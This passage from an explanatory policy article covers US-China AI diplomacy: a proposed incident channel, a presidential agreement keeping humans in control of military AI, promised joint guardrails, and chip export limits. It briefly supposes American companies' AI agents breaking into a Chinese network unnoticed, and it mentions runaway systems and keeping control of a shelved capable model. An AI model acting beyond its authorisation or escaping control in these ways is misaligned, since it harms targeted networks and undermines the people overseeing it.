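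The incident channel is probably the most practical part. A warning about a runaway system helps both countries, whichever is ahead, and neither has to give up anything first, so the channel avoids the sequencing problem that defeated the Baruch plan. But the announcement gave no starting date and, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

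Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries can have such a channel, each would need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Congress has passed no broad law on AI, so an American company could notice that its agents had broken into a Chinese network before anyone in Washington did.

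On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The exchange due by November seems to have become part of that summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and press accounts of the summit mention no separate session.

The summit produced two announcements on AI:

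- **Human control.** Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never start a major military action by itself. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this.
- **Joint guardrails.** Trump said the same day that he and Xi would set some limits on AI together, because the technology "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable.

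The first goes further than a similar 2024 understanding, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is hard to define, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still technically involved in the decision. Compliance is even harder to check, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported at the end of November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had meanwhile announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

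Trump's promise of guardrails was a real change from two months earlier, when he had been reluctant to add any. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that talks can go much further. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder to negotiate.

### Which commitments are binding

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it prepares for |
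|---|---|---|
| Limits on China's access to advanced chips | Companies, by law | Keeping the lead |
| NSPM-11 | Federal agencies. Companies take part if willing. | Faster military use of AI, and protection from theft |
| Super Intelligence Force | The officials in it | Mainly keeping the lead |
| Restricted access to Mythos Preview | Nobody, since Anthropic set its own terms | Using a short lead for defence |
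| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody, since OpenAI can reverse it | Keeping control of a capable model |
| White House accord | Nobody legally | Safer management of AI companies |
| US-China incident channel | Both governments, once they agree on how it works | Emergencies, whoever is ahead |
| Human control of major military action | Both presidents' word | Limits on military use |

The strictest rules are those that hold China back. In November the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to cover advanced chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, one of the gaps Anthropic had complained about in May. China threatened countermeasures. Even these rules depend on a divided administration. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hostile. Trump has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence, although Bessent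 says China has ordered few of them. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips, but conceded that China would make its own if it could not buy them.

He also promised to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. The penalties would keep the machines under American control, but they would rule out the exchange of vulnerable data centres that Plan A relies on to punish cheating.

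More detailed plans may exist in secret, since NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. Secrecy would be normal for military plans, but a promise of restraint cannot reassure a rival that doesn't know about it, and companies and hospitals cannot follow a plan for what to do if the lead ends unless they have seen it.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.
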